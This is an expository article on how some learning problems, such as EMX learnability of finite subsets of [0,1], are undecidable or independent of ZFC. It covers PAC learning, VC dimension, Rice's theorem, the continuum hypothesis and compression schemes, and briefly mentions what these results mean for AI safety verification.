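# Undecidability and independence in learning theory, and what they mean for AI safety guarantees

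## What do learnable, undecidable and independent mean?

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a machine can work out a general rule from examples, and how many examples it needs. Most questions in the field have answers that somebody has proved or may yet prove. But for some learning problems, the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute that a successful learner exists. For others, a successful learner exists as a mathematical function, but no computer program can do the same job. Similarly, for some questions about trained neural networks, no program gives the right answer for every network.

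These results bear on AI safety because a guarantee about a learned system is a mathematical claim, for instance that the system errs on at most one input in a thousand, or that it never produces a certain output. Whether the theorems show that nobody can verify an advanced AI system depends on exactly what each one rules out. The word "undecidable" can cause confusion here because mathematicians use it in two different senses, neither of which means that a problem takes too much computation to solve in practice.

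### Learning from examples

Suppose a pipe freezes below some temperature, and a learner has to find that temperature. It sees the temperatures on several days, each labeled 1 if the pipe froze and 0 if it did not. The class of candidate rules contains, for each number *a*, the rule that labels every temperature below *a* with 1 and every other temperature with 0. An unknown probability distribution generates the temperatures, and the error of a guess is the probability that it mislabels a new temperature from the same distribution.

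No learner can guarantee zero error here, because the sample may contain no day close to the cutoff. Nor can it guarantee low error, because the sample may be unrepresentative. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning allows for both problems. A class is PAC learnable if there is a learner such that, for every error ε and failure probability δ above zero, some number m of examples is enough for it to produce a rule with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee must also hold for any larger number of examples, and the same m must work for every true rule in the class and every distribution. The smallest such m is the learner's sample complexity. In the "agnostic" version, no rule in the class has to fit the labels perfectly, and the learner's error must be within ε of the best rule's error.

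The guarantee covers only new points from the distribution that produced the examples. The definition also leaves open what counts as a learner. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) characterize the learnable classes by allowing a learner to be any mathematical function from samples to rules, whether or not a program could compute it.

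Cutoffs on a line are easy to learn, even though there are infinitely many of them. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a short proof. The learner chooses any cutoff that fits the sample. We mark off two strips, one just below the true cutoff and one just above it, each with probability ε. If the sample contains a point in each strip, the chosen cutoff must lie within the strips, so its error is at most ε. The chance that m random points all miss a given strip is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance of missing at least one strip is therefore at most 2e^(−εm), which drops to δ once m reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. For 5% error with 99% confidence, 106 examples are enough.

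Learning takes more examples when a class can produce a greater variety of labellings. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Cutoffs shatter any single point, since the cutoff can lie on either side of it. They can't shatter a pair, because a cutoff that gives 0 to the lower point also gives 0 to the higher one, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, and upright rectangles in the plane have 4. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a class of sine waves whose only parameter is the frequency and whose VC dimension is infinite.

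If a class shatters 2m points, no learner can reliably learn it from only m examples. At least half of those points remain unseen, and the labels on the seen points carry no information about the rest, because however the rest are labelled, some rule in the class fits all the labels. More exactly, for any learner there is a distribution and a true rule for which, with probability at least 1/7, the error is at least 1/8. If the VC dimension is infinite, this holds for every m, so the class is not PAC learnable.

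Conversely, every class with a finite VC dimension d is PAC learnable. The number of ways such a class can label m points grows no faster than m^d, while the number of possible labellings is 2^m, so a bad rule in the class is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. Together, the two directions give the characterization theorem: a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. When it is finite, any learner that always returns a rule from the class that fits the whole sample will succeed. The number of examples it needs is proportional to d/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

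Blumer and colleagues state the theorem for "well-behaved" classes. This is a measurability condition, meaning that certain sets of samples must have a well-defined probability. The condition makes set theory relevant to the theorem, as a later example shows.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program p and input x, whether p eventually halts on x. Running p may not settle the question, because a program that is still running after an hour may be about to finish or may run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer correctly for every p and x.

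Poonen (2012) sketches the argument in *Undecidable problems*. Suppose such a tool existed. A program is a string of symbols, so one program can be the input to another. We could therefore use the tool to write a program H that, on input x, loops forever if program x halts when run on its own text, and halts if program x does not. When run on its own text, H would halt exactly when it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so the tool cannot exist.

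Running p for long enough will show that it halts, if it does, but no amount of running will show that it never halts.

Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to almost every other property of a program's behaviour. A semantic property is a property of what a program computes, such as "returns the square of its input" or "never outputs the word *yes*". If two programs give the same outputs on the same inputs, both have the property or neither does. "Contains fewer than a hundred lines" is not semantic, because it describes the code. Rice's theorem is that no program decides a semantic property correctly for all programs, unless the property is trivial, which means that every program has it or none does.

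For the proof, suppose that a checker does decide some nontrivial semantic property. Consider a program that loops forever on every input, and assume that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, work with the opposite property instead, which the same checker decides.) Since the property is nontrivial, some program b has it. Now take any program a and any input i, and write a new program t:

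1. On input j, t first runs a on i and ignores the result.
2. Then t runs b on j and returns whatever b returns.

If a halts on i, then t computes exactly what b computes, so t has the property. If a never halts on i, then t never gets past its first step, so it loops on every input and lacks the property. We could therefore determine whether a halts on i by giving the checker the text of t, without running t. The checker would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

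Rice's theorem concerns a single checker that must be right about every program. It does not rule out a checker that is right about a restricted kind of program, a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", or a proof about one particular program. Arguments that use the theorem to show that AI systems can't be verified therefore depend on how useful these alternatives are.

### Axioms, models and the sizes of infinity

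Mathematicians can write nearly all of mathematics in the language of sets and derive it from one list of assumptions, ZFC, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms with the axiom of choice. For example, two of the axioms are that an infinite set exists and that all the subsets of a given set together form a set. The axiom of choice is that, from any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick a member of each, even when there is no rule for choosing them. A proof is a finite chain of steps from the axioms, and a program can check each step. So a program can list every theorem of ZFC by going through all strings of symbols, shortest first, and printing the conclusion of each valid proof.

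Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows in its modern form that any consistent system of axioms that a program can list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some statement of arithmetic neither provable nor refutable. Such a statement is independent of the axioms. Adding it as a new axiom produces a system with its own independent statements. The second theorem shows that no such system can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so no statement is independent of it. This is why results about independence from ZFC include the condition "if ZFC is consistent".

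Mathematicians usually prove independence by building models, since failing to find a proof doesn't establish it. A model of some axioms is a structure in which all of them are true, and whatever follows from the axioms is true in every model. If a statement is true in one model and false in another, the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. The oldest example is Euclid's parallel postulate, which implies that at most one parallel to a given line passes through a point off that line. The postulate holds in the flat plane and fails in the hyperbolic plane, while Euclid's other axioms, suitably completed, hold in both. This is why two thousand years of attempts to derive the postulate from the other axioms failed.

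The continuum hypothesis, the most famous statement independent of ZFC, concerns sizes of infinity. Two sets have the same size if their members pair off with none left over. The whole numbers have size aleph-0, the smallest infinite size, and a set no larger than this is countable. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Given any list of real numbers, one can construct a number that differs from the first in its first decimal place, from the second in its second, and so on, so it is not on the list. The next sizes after aleph-0 are aleph-1, aleph-2, and so on without end. Mathematicians call the size of the set of real numbers the continuum, and it is one of the sizes above aleph-0. The continuum hypothesis is the statement that it is aleph-1, which means that no set is larger than the whole numbers and smaller than the reals.

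Gödel found a model of ZFC in which the continuum hypothesis is true, by keeping only the sets that can be built up in stages from definitions. In 1963 Paul Cohen found models in which it is false. His method, forcing, enlarges a model by adding new real numbers. Adding enough of them makes the continuum larger than aleph-1, or even larger than aleph-k for every whole number k. A learning problem called EMX, or "estimating the maximum", is solvable in some of these models and unsolvable in others.

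The measurability condition in the characterization theorem is a first example of how this can affect learning. If the continuum hypothesis holds, one can reorder the points between 0 and 1 so that each point has only countably many points before it. Suppose each rule is a set of points that get the label 1, and the possible rules are the whole interval and, for each point, the set containing that point and all the points before it. Of any two rules, one contains the other, so the VC dimension is 1. Now suppose the true rule is the whole interval, and the learner returns the smallest rule that contains every sample point labeled 1. However large the sample, the learner returns a countable set, which has probability zero under the uniform distribution. The learner therefore fits every example in the sample but mislabels a new point with probability 1.

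Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, notes that this class is still PAC learnable, because a learner that tries the whole interval first succeeds. Pestov also shows that under Martin's Axiom, an additional axiom weaker than the continuum hypothesis, finite VC dimension guarantees that some PAC learner exists even where the measurability condition fails, provided the individual rules still have well-defined probabilities. It was unclear whether the failure of fitting learners itself needed an extra axiom until Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026) proved that it does not. Instead of countable stretches, they use a growing chain of sets, each of length zero, whose union does not have length zero. Such a chain exists in ZFC alone. They show that one learner which always fits the data fails on their class, but not that the class is unlearnable. These results don't affect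 ordinary applications. The theorem holds for every countable class, and Pestov says that arguably every class arising in theory or practice is regular enough, which is why textbooks tend not to mention the condition.

### Three limits, and a bridge between two of them

Independence is a relation between one statement and one set of axioms, and a stronger set of axioms may settle the statement. An infinite family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable when no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. A single question can't be undecidable in this sense because, as Poonen points out, one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. A finite family can't be undecidable either, because a program can store a table of the answers. Papers use "undecidable" for both phenomena, so misreadings are common. Taylor (2019) notes in *Learnability Can Be Independent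 of ZFC Axioms* that the original paper on EMX uses "undecidable" to mean independent of ZFC.

An intractable problem is decidable, but the time needed to solve it grows too fast for any algorithm to be practical on large inputs. One example is computing the VC dimension of a finite class on a finite domain. An algorithm can check every labelling of every subset of the domain, and it always finishes, but a domain of 300 points has about 2 × 10^90 subsets. Marcus Schaefer proved in 1999 that, for classes given by a compact description, the problem is complete for a level of the complexity hierarchy above NP, so a fast general method is very unlikely.

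Questions about whether programs halt can be intractable, undecidable or independent. Whether a program halts within N steps is decidable, because we can run it for N steps, but this is intractable in practice if N is 2^100. Whether a program ever halts is undecidable, because no algorithm answers correctly for every program. Independence can arise for a single program, such as one that goes through the theorems of ZFC and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, this program runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove that it does.

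That last case is an example of how undecidability produces independence. Poonen gives the argument. Suppose that a program can translate each question in an undecidable family into a statement of arithmetic, and that ZFC is sound for arithmetic, which means that whatever it proves about whole numbers is true. If ZFC could prove or refute every one of these statements, a program could answer any question in the family by translating it and listing the theorems of ZFC until either the statement or its negation turned up. Soundness would make the answer correct, so this procedure would decide the family, which is impossible. ZFC therefore leaves at least one of the statements unsettled. It must leave infinitely many unsettled, since a program could handle finitely many exceptions with a table.

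*On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) applies this to learning. Suppose a program describes each class of rules by listing its rules. By Rice's theorem, it is then undecidable in general whether a class has finite VC dimension. So if ZFC is sound for arithmetic, there are infinitely many classes that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove to be PAC learnable.

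Independence does not imply undecidability. The continuum hypothesis, for example, is independent of ZFC, but it is a single statement, and no undecidable family comes with it. It also differs in kind from the independent statements that undecidability produces. If ZFC cannot settle whether a program halts, then the program never halts, because a record of a halting run would be a proof that it halts. Some models of ZFC do contain a "step" at which it halts, but the number of that step is nonstandard, meaning that it counts as a whole number in the model but is larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Sterkenburg reports that most scholars in the foundations of mathematics would find it implausible that such a question has no true answer merely because the axioms do not settle it. There is no comparable agreement about the continuum hypothesis, and some hold that it has no true answer.

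## How can learnability depend on the size of the continuum?

*On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem where the continuum hypothesis matters, even though a learner sees only finitely many examples. The learner is given random points from an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and must name a finite set that has most of the probability. If only finitely many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the real numbers, some learner succeeds with a fixed number of examples. If infinitely many do, every learner fails, however many examples it gets. ZFC does not settle which is true.

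### Choosing an advertisement

The 2019 journal version of the paper starts with a website owner who has to choose an advertisement. The owner knows which people each ad appeals to, but not who will visit the site. Taylor gives a small example with four possible visitors and three ads. The first ad appeals to visitors 1 and 4, the second to visitors 2, 3 and 4, and the third to visitors 2 and 3. The owner watches the site for a while and picks the ad that would have appealed to the most visitors. With three ads this works well, because after enough visits the share of visitors each ad would have appealed to is close to the true probability that it appeals to a visitor.

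EMX is the general form of this problem. It consists of a domain X (the possible visitors), a family of subsets of X (one for each ad), and an unknown distribution on X. From m independent draws, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, pick a member of the family whose probability is within ε of the largest that the family allows. As in PAC learning, the same m has to work for every distribution. EMX stands for "expectation maximization" in the preprint and "estimating the maximum" in the journal version, but the problem is unrelated to the statistical algorithm called expectation maximization.

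The examples in EMX have no labels, and the learner is not penalized for including too many points. EMX would therefore be trivial if the learner could answer with the whole domain. The definition prevents this by requiring the answer to be a member of the family.

In the case that leads to set theory, the family consists of all finite subsets of [0,1], and the unknown distribution assigns all its probability to finitely many points. Those points form a finite set with probability 1, so the largest possible probability is 1. With ε and δ both equal to 1/3, the learner must, at least two times out of three, find a finite set with probability at least 2/3.

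Returning the sample is not enough. If the distribution is uniform on a million points, 100 examples cover at most 0.01% of the probability. The learner has to return points outside the sample, without being given their number or location.

This would be easy if the points were whole numbers, since the learner could return every number up to the largest one in the sample. Taylor compares this to the Allies' problem in the Second World War of estimating how many tanks Germany had built from the serial numbers on captured ones. If we draw one more number after the m examples, the learner's set misses it only if it is larger than all the others. Each of the m + 1 draws is equally likely to be larger than all the others, so the chance that the last one is can be at most 1/(m + 1). The expected missing probability is therefore at most 1/(m + 1), whatever the distribution.

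The method works because each whole number has only finitely many others before it. No ordering of [0,1] has this property, because we could then list all of its points by how many come before each one, and [0,1] is uncountable.

### The compression game

To find out what is possible on larger domains, Ben-David and colleagues turn the problem into a game for two cooperating players, who can agree on any strategy in advance. The compressor receives a finite set of points from X and passes some of them to the reconstructor. The reconstructor must then name a finite set that contains all the original points, including those the compressor left out. Passing on every point always works, so the question is whether the players can succeed with fewer.

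On a finite domain, the compressor doesn't need to pass on any points, because the reconstructor can output the whole domain. On the whole numbers, the compressor only needs to pass on the largest number in its sample, and the reconstructor outputs every number up to it.

A monotone compression scheme from m points to d is a winning strategy when the compressor receives m points and keeps only d of them. The scheme is a function that maps any d points to a finite set. Every set of m points must include some d points that the function maps to a set containing all m. The definition extends to other families of sets; the reconstructor then names a member of the family instead of an arbitrary finite set.

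### Two points and seventeen examples

If the continuum hypothesis is true, two points are enough for [0,1]. The interval then has size aleph-1, and, as in the earlier measurability example, we can reorder its points so that each has only countably many before it. We can then give each point x its own list of the points before it, with a first, a second, a third and so on. The axiom of choice guarantees that the order and all the lists exist, but gives no way to compute them.

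Suppose the compressor receives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.5 comes last in the new order. The other two numbers are then on the list for 0.5, which might begin 0.9, 0.2, 0.31, 0.7. The compressor keeps 0.5, the latest point, and 0.7, which is further down the list than 0.2. The reconstructor receives 0.5 and 0.7, determines that 0.5 is the later of the two, finds 0.7 in fourth place on the list for 0.5, and outputs 0.5 and the first four entries. This finite set contains the missing 0.2. The same strategy works for a set of any finite size, and the compressor never has to keep more than two points.

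The strategy gives a learner, which keeps the same two sample points as the compressor would and returns the set that the reconstructor would name. A posting titled *Learnability* on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics describes the same learner in two stages. First, the points up to the latest one in the sample form a countable set that probably contains most of the probability mass. Then a finite initial part of that set's list also contains most of the mass.

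We can work out how many examples this takes by drawing one new point after the m examples and asking which two points the compressor would keep from all m + 1. If it would not keep the new point, the learner has already kept the same two, and its answer contains the new point. So the learner can miss the new point only if the compressor would keep it. All m + 1 points are independent draws from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the new one, and the compressor keeps at most two. The expected missing probability is therefore at most 2/(m + 1).

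With 17 examples, this bound is 2/18, or 1/9. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. If the average is at most 1/9, the quantity reaches 1/3 with probability at most 1/3. So with 17 examples, the missing probability is below 1/3 at least two times out of three, even if the distribution is spread over a billion points. Markov's inequality is crude, so this learner may need fewer than 17 examples.

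The restriction to distributions on finitely many points (or countably many, in the preprint) is essential. Suppose three points are drawn at random from the uniform distribution on [0,1]. The compressor leaves out one of them, and that one lies in the finite set that the other two determine. By symmetry, the third point drawn should lie in the set determined by the first two with probability at least 1/3. But that set is always finite, and a uniformly random point falls in a given finite set with probability zero. There is no contradiction because the order and the lists are too irregular for the event to have a well-defined probability. *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (Hart, 2019) proves that no Borel measurable function can serve as an EMX learner here. In 1986 Chris Freiling used a similar thought experiment, with darts thrown at the number line, to argue that the continuum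 hypothesis is false. Ben-David and colleagues remark that their results are closely related to Freiling's axioms.

### Larger domains need more kept points

The same idea extends beyond aleph-1. A domain of size aleph-2 can be ordered so that each point has at most aleph-1 points before it. The compressor keeps the latest point in this order. The remaining points lie in a set of size at most aleph-1, so keeping two more is enough. By the same argument, k + 1 kept points are enough for a domain of size aleph-k.

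It is harder to show that the players can't do better. The simplest case is an uncountable domain where the compressor keeps one point. Suppose that from any pair of points the compressor could keep one, and the reconstructor could then name a finite set containing both. Choose a countably infinite subset Y of the domain. The finite sets that the reconstructor names on receiving points of Y have a countable union, so some point x lies outside both Y and that union. Now give the compressor x and any y from Y. If it kept y, the reconstructor's set would not contain x, so it must keep x. The set that the reconstructor names on receiving x must therefore contain every y in Y, which is impossible because Y is infinite and the set is finite.

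In general, let Y be an infinite subset of X that is smaller than X, and suppose that X has a scheme from n + 1 points to n. There are no more ways to choose n points from Y than there are points in Y, and the reconstructor turns each choice into one finite set. The union of these sets is therefore no larger than Y, so some point x of X lies outside both the union and Y. Take any n points of Y, add x, and compress the n + 1 points to n. The compressor has to keep x, because the reconstructor cannot recover x from points of Y alone, so it keeps x and n − 1 of the points from Y. Since x is the same every time, the players can agree on it beforehand and pass on only the other n − 1 points. So Y has a scheme from n points to n − 1.

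Suppose that a domain of size aleph-(k+1) had a scheme from k + 2 points to k + 1. Then a subset of size aleph-k would have one from k + 1 to k, and so on down to a subset of size aleph-0 with a scheme from one point to none. A reconstruction from no points always gives the same finite set, which can't contain every point of an infinite domain. The last scheme is therefore impossible, and so is the first.

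This proves the paper's central theorem, that an infinite set has size at most aleph-k exactly when its finite subsets have a monotone compression scheme from k + 2 points to k + 1. For k = 1 and the set [0,1], the theorem implies that the players of this finite game can compress three points to two if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true.

The preprint also considers an easier game, in which the reconstructor must recover only one of the omitted points. Whether the players can succeed still depends on the size of the infinite domain. For example, when the compressor receives four points and keeps two, the players can recover a third point on a domain of size aleph-1 but not on one of size aleph-3. Ben-David and colleagues left the case of aleph-2 open.

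The two versions of the paper number this result differently. The preprint's introduction states that k kept points are enough exactly when the domain is smaller than aleph-k, while the journal version states that k + 1 kept points are enough exactly when the domain's size is at most aleph-k. The two statements are equivalent. In both, aleph-1 is the largest size for which two points are enough. The preprint switches to the journal's numbering in its proofs.

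### From learners to compression and back

Ben-David and colleagues show how to turn any successful learner into a compression scheme. Learning is therefore impossible on a domain too large for such a scheme, even if the learner uses some other method.

Suppose a learner uses d examples and meets the requirement with ε and δ equal to 1/3. Let m be 3d/2, rounded up. The reconstructor receives m points, forms every possible sequence of d examples from them, including those with repetitions, and computes the learner's answer to each. It then outputs the finite set containing the m points and all the points in these answers.

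Any m + 1 points include one that the reconstructor can recover from the other m, so the compressor can leave it out. If some set S of m + 1 points were an exception, the learner's answer would never include a point of S that was not among its examples. Let the unknown distribution be uniform on S. Given any d examples, the learner's answer contains at most d of the m + 1 points, so the probability of that answer is at most d/(m + 1), which is less than 2/3. The learner then fails on every possible sample, which contradicts the assumption that it succeeds at least two times out of three.

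The proof also shows how learners fail when the continuum is larger than every aleph-k and no scheme exists. For any learner that uses 1,000 examples, there are 1,501 points in [0,1] such that, when its examples all come from these points, its answer includes none of the points it hasn't seen. If the distribution is uniform on those points, the answer always misses at least 501 of them. A learner that uses a million examples fails in the same way on a larger finite set. The model of set theory therefore determines whether every function from samples to finite sets fails on some finite set of points.

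In the other direction, the players can compress a set of any larger size to m points by repeatedly using a scheme that reduces m + 1 points to m. The compressor reduces the first m + 1 points to m, adds the next point, reduces again, and continues until only m points remain. The reconstructor reverses this by applying its function to the m points, then to every choice of m points from the result, and so on for as many rounds as there were reductions. Each round recovers at least the point removed in the corresponding reduction, and the set stays finite throughout.

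A learner can use these schemes much as it did for aleph-1. The compressor's choice may now change when a new point arrives, so the learner returns every point that the reconstructor would produce from any m of its n examples. Among n + 1 points, there are m from which the reconstructor recovers all the rest. If the new point is not one of these m, then all m are in the sample and the learner's answer includes the new point. The expected probability left outside the answer is therefore at most m/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows.

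For finite subsets of a domain, learnability and compressibility are therefore equivalent. If a learner exists for ε = δ = 1/3, then learners exist for every ε and δ. The preprint proves the same equivalence for any family in which every two members fit inside a third, such as the convex polygons in the plane. It also shows that, for these families, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε when δ is fixed. Estimating the probability of a single set to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, so the learner can find a nearly optimal set without accurately estimating its probability.

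### What ZFC leaves open

As Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) summarize in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, the ZFC axioms allow the continuum to be aleph-j for any whole number j from 1 upward. It can also be larger than aleph-omega, the smallest size above all of these, but it can't be aleph-omega itself. The finite subsets of [0,1] are EMX learnable in models of ZFC where the continuum is smaller than aleph-omega, but not in models where it is larger. If ZFC is consistent, it therefore neither proves nor refutes that a learner for these subsets exists.

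Even if we assume that some learner exists, ZFC does not determine how many examples it needs. If the continuum is aleph-2, three kept points are enough, and the earlier calculation gives 26 examples instead of 17. For aleph-k it gives 9(k + 1) − 1. The conversion from learners to compression also gives a lower limit. If the continuum is aleph-100, a learner needs at least 67 examples to meet the requirement, and 908 are enough. ZFC is consistent with each of these values of the continuum, so no fixed number of examples is provably enough.

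The proof uses only the number of points in [0,1], so any other domain with as many points as there are real numbers would give the same result.

### An older theorem about infinite sizes

The set-theoretic half of the argument has a precedent from more than sixty years earlier. Kuratowski (1951) showed, in *Sur une caractérisation des alephs*, that a set X has size at most aleph-k exactly when the space of all sequences of k + 2 points of X splits into k + 2 parts, one for each coordinate, such that every line parallel to a coordinate's axis meets that coordinate's part in only finitely many points.

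For pairs (m, n) of whole numbers, one part contains the pairs with m ≤ n, and the other contains the pairs with m > n. For any fixed n, only finitely many values of m put the pair in the first part, and for any fixed m, only finitely many values of n put the pair in the second.

Hart shows how to turn such a division into a compression scheme. Given k + 2 points, the compressor writes them as a sequence, checks which part the sequence belongs to, and leaves out the corresponding coordinate. The remaining k + 1 points could have come from only finitely many sequences, so the reconstructor can list every point in those sequences. For pairs of whole numbers, this means leaving out the smaller number, as before. For aleph-1, Hart's version of the division sorts triples by finding the latest of the three points and comparing the other two on that point's list, which is the two-point strategy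 again. Ben-David and colleagues added the link between this kind of combinatorics and learning.

### Why no dimension can characterize EMX

A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Researchers have found similar dimensions for other kinds of learning, including classification with several labels and the prediction of real numbers, and hoped to find one for learning in general. The EMX result shows that no dimension of the familiar kind can cover every kind of learning.

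For each of the familiar dimensions, a finite amount of evidence can demonstrate a lower bound. For example, three points and eight rules from the class that label them in all eight ways are enough to show that the class has VC dimension at least 3. Ben-David and colleagues call this finite character. Their formal definition is broader. A property has finite character if ZFC proves it equivalent to a formula that refers only to points of the domain and members of the family, in phrases such as "for every point" or "there is a member".

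Independence alone does not rule out a dimension of finite character. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra explain that a different model of ZFC may contain a different domain or family, and the dimension may change along with learnability. The proof therefore needs two models with the same domain and family, where the family is learnable in only one of them.

The preprint uses two models, one inside the other, with the same whole numbers, real numbers and finite sets of real numbers, so the learning problem is identical in both. In the smaller model, the continuum is larger than aleph-omega, and no number of examples is enough for learning. The larger model contains additional functions, one of which pairs off the real numbers with a set of size aleph-1. The continuum hypothesis is therefore true in the larger model, and 17 examples are enough there. The learner that works in the larger model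 is one of the additional functions.

A property of finite character depends only on the points, the members of the family, and which points belong to which members. These are the same in both models, so the property is true in both or false in both. EMX learnability differs between the models, so no such property can be equivalent to it. The theorem also rules out a rougher test of this kind that holds only for families learnable from some fixed number of examples and fails only for families that need more than 17.

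Some quantities characterize EMX learnability for families like this one, such as the smallest number of points the compressor has to keep. But finite evidence can't show that this number is large, because showing that two points are not enough, for example, requires ruling out every function the reconstructor might use.

A learning problem can also lack a dimension for reasons unrelated to set theory. Lechner and Ben-David (2023), in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, prove a similar result for the much more ordinary task of estimating an unknown distribution from samples when we know that it belongs to a given class. Suppose that a class is unlearnable exactly when it satisfies every condition on some list, and that whenever a class satisfies one of these conditions, finitely many of its members are enough to show it.

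For each k, one class contains every distribution that gives probability 1 − 1/k to 0 and spreads the rest evenly over a finite set of positive whole numbers. This class is unlearnable because the set can be arbitrarily large, and the learner must identify much of it to achieve a small enough error. The class therefore satisfies every condition, and finitely many of its members are enough to satisfy condition k. Combining these members for all k gives a new class that also satisfies every condition, so it should be unlearnable.

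But the class is learnable. For any target error, all but finitely many of its members are so close to the distribution that always gives 0 that the learner can treat them as that distribution. This leaves finitely many candidates, and a learner can always choose well among those. So no such list of conditions exists, and the proof does not involve the continuum.

*On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for bandit problems, in which a learner tries actions one at a time and sees only the reward of the action it chose. No dimension of finite character distinguishes the learnable classes from the others, even among classes that ZFC proves to be learnable.

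## Which other learning problems cannot be settled in ZFC?

In at least four other learning problems, as in EMX, whether a learner exists depends on how large some infinite set is. Nearest-neighbour classification depends on whether there is a kind of infinite size that ZFC cannot prove to exist. Proving a well-known failure in ordinary PAC learning seemed for decades to require the continuum hypothesis, until a 2026 proof showed that ZFC is enough.

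None of these results comes from coding the halting problem into a class of rules, a separate method that also applies beyond EMX. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) uses it to show that no algorithm can decide learnability in general for binary classification or for two models of online learning.

### Problems that contain EMX

In class-ratio learning, the learner sees unlabeled points and the share of them that the true rule labels 1. It must find a rule that labels about the right share of the whole distribution 1, though not necessarily the right points. Predicting a candidate's vote total from polls is an example. *On the Complexity of Learning a Class Ratio from Unlabeled Data* (Fish and Reyzin, 2020) shows that ZFC does not settle whether some classes of rules are learnable in this sense.

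For the finite subsets of [0,1], whether a learner exists depends on the size of the continuum if the learner must answer with a rule from the class. Suppose the true rule labels every point that can occur 1. The learner then knows that the share of points labeled 1 is 100%, so it has to name a finite set with probability close to 1. This is EMX, so no learner exists in the models of ZFC where EMX is unlearnable. In the other models, the learner can find a finite set with most of the probability and then look inside it for a subset with the right share.

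Bandit learning is a much more common problem. The learner has a set of options, called arms, and sees the reward of each arm it tries. It knows a class of possible reward functions but not which one is true. After a bounded number of tries, it must name an arm whose reward is within ε of the best. In *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* (2023), Hanneke and Yang constructed a class of reward functions, with the real numbers as arms, for which ZFC does not settle whether such a learner exists.

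Their construction gives each finite set its own arm, whose reward increases with the set's probability under a hidden distribution. To find a nearly optimal arm, the learner must therefore name a finite set with nearly all the probability. The learner can sample by pulling one of the other arms at random and converting its reward into a random point from the hidden distribution, or from a distribution very close to it. This means any EMX learner can solve the bandit problem.

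The converse is harder to prove. A bandit learner could pull the arm for some finite set and use the rewards to work out the set's exact probability, which cannot be determined from a finite sample. Hanneke and Yang avoid this problem by running the bandit learner without the information in those rewards. They then build a monotone compression scheme from the sequence of arms it pulls, and this scheme gives an EMX learner.

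The result also applies to learners that must limit the total reward they lose while exploring, because Hanneke and Yang prove that the same classes are learnable in both senses. But the construction uses noise-free rewards, which are exact real numbers, so a single pull can convey a whole sample point. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2024) determines which classes are learnable when the rewards are noisy enough. Hanneke and Yang give a simple criterion for when every reward is 0 or 1.

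In *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data*, Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2025) proved that learnability can be independent of ZFC in classification with more than two labels, when the learner must be proper, meaning that its answer must belong to the class being learned. According to Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, this proof also relates the problem to EMX.

A simple class shows why properness matters. For each finite subset F of [0,1], let one rule label the points of F "inside" and every other point with the name of F. A single example from outside F identifies the rule. If every example is labeled "inside", a proper learner must choose a finite set that contains most of the probability, which is the EMX problem. An improper learner could label every point "inside" with low error, whatever the size of the continuum.

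### Learning from positive examples only

In November 2026, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra proved an independence result without reducing the problem to EMX. Their learner sees only points that the true rule labels 1. Medical records, for example, list confirmed cases of a disease but rarely show that a patient does not have it. The learner must again be proper. Its error is measured on the whole distribution, so it cannot safely label too many points 1.

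Their class is defined on an infinite set A and a separate list of "markers" b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. For each marker, one rule labels that marker and all of A with 1. For each single point of the domain, another rule labels only that point with 1. The class has VC dimension two.

Suppose the sample contains several different points of A and no marker. The safe answer would be A, but A is not in the class. The learner can return a single point and miss most of the positive examples, or it can return A with some marker, which may be a frequent point that the true rule labels 0.

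A randomized learner can solve this problem by choosing a marker at random from a long list, which makes a harmful choice unlikely. This works in ZFC, whatever the size of A. A deterministic learner can only vary its marker with the sample, and whether it can do this well enough depends on the size of A.

To show that it fails when A is very large, we fix a sample size n and colour each set of n points in A by the learner's answer. The colour is 0 if the answer is a single point, and j if the answer is A with the marker bⱼ. This uses at most countably many colours.

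Ramsey's theorem guarantees that if we colour the n-point subsets of an infinite set with finitely many colours, some infinite subset has all its n-point subsets the same colour. The Erdős–Rado theorem extends this to infinitely many colours, but only for much larger sets. A set the size of the real numbers is too small even when we colour only pairs. If we colour each pair of infinite binary sequences by the first position where they differ, no three sequences give three pairs of the same colour, because two of the three must agree at any given position.

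The theorem applies for every n if A has size at least beth-omega, which is larger than the size of any set we can reach from the real numbers by taking the set of all subsets finitely many times. Every such A has an infinite subset on which the learner always gives the same kind of answer.

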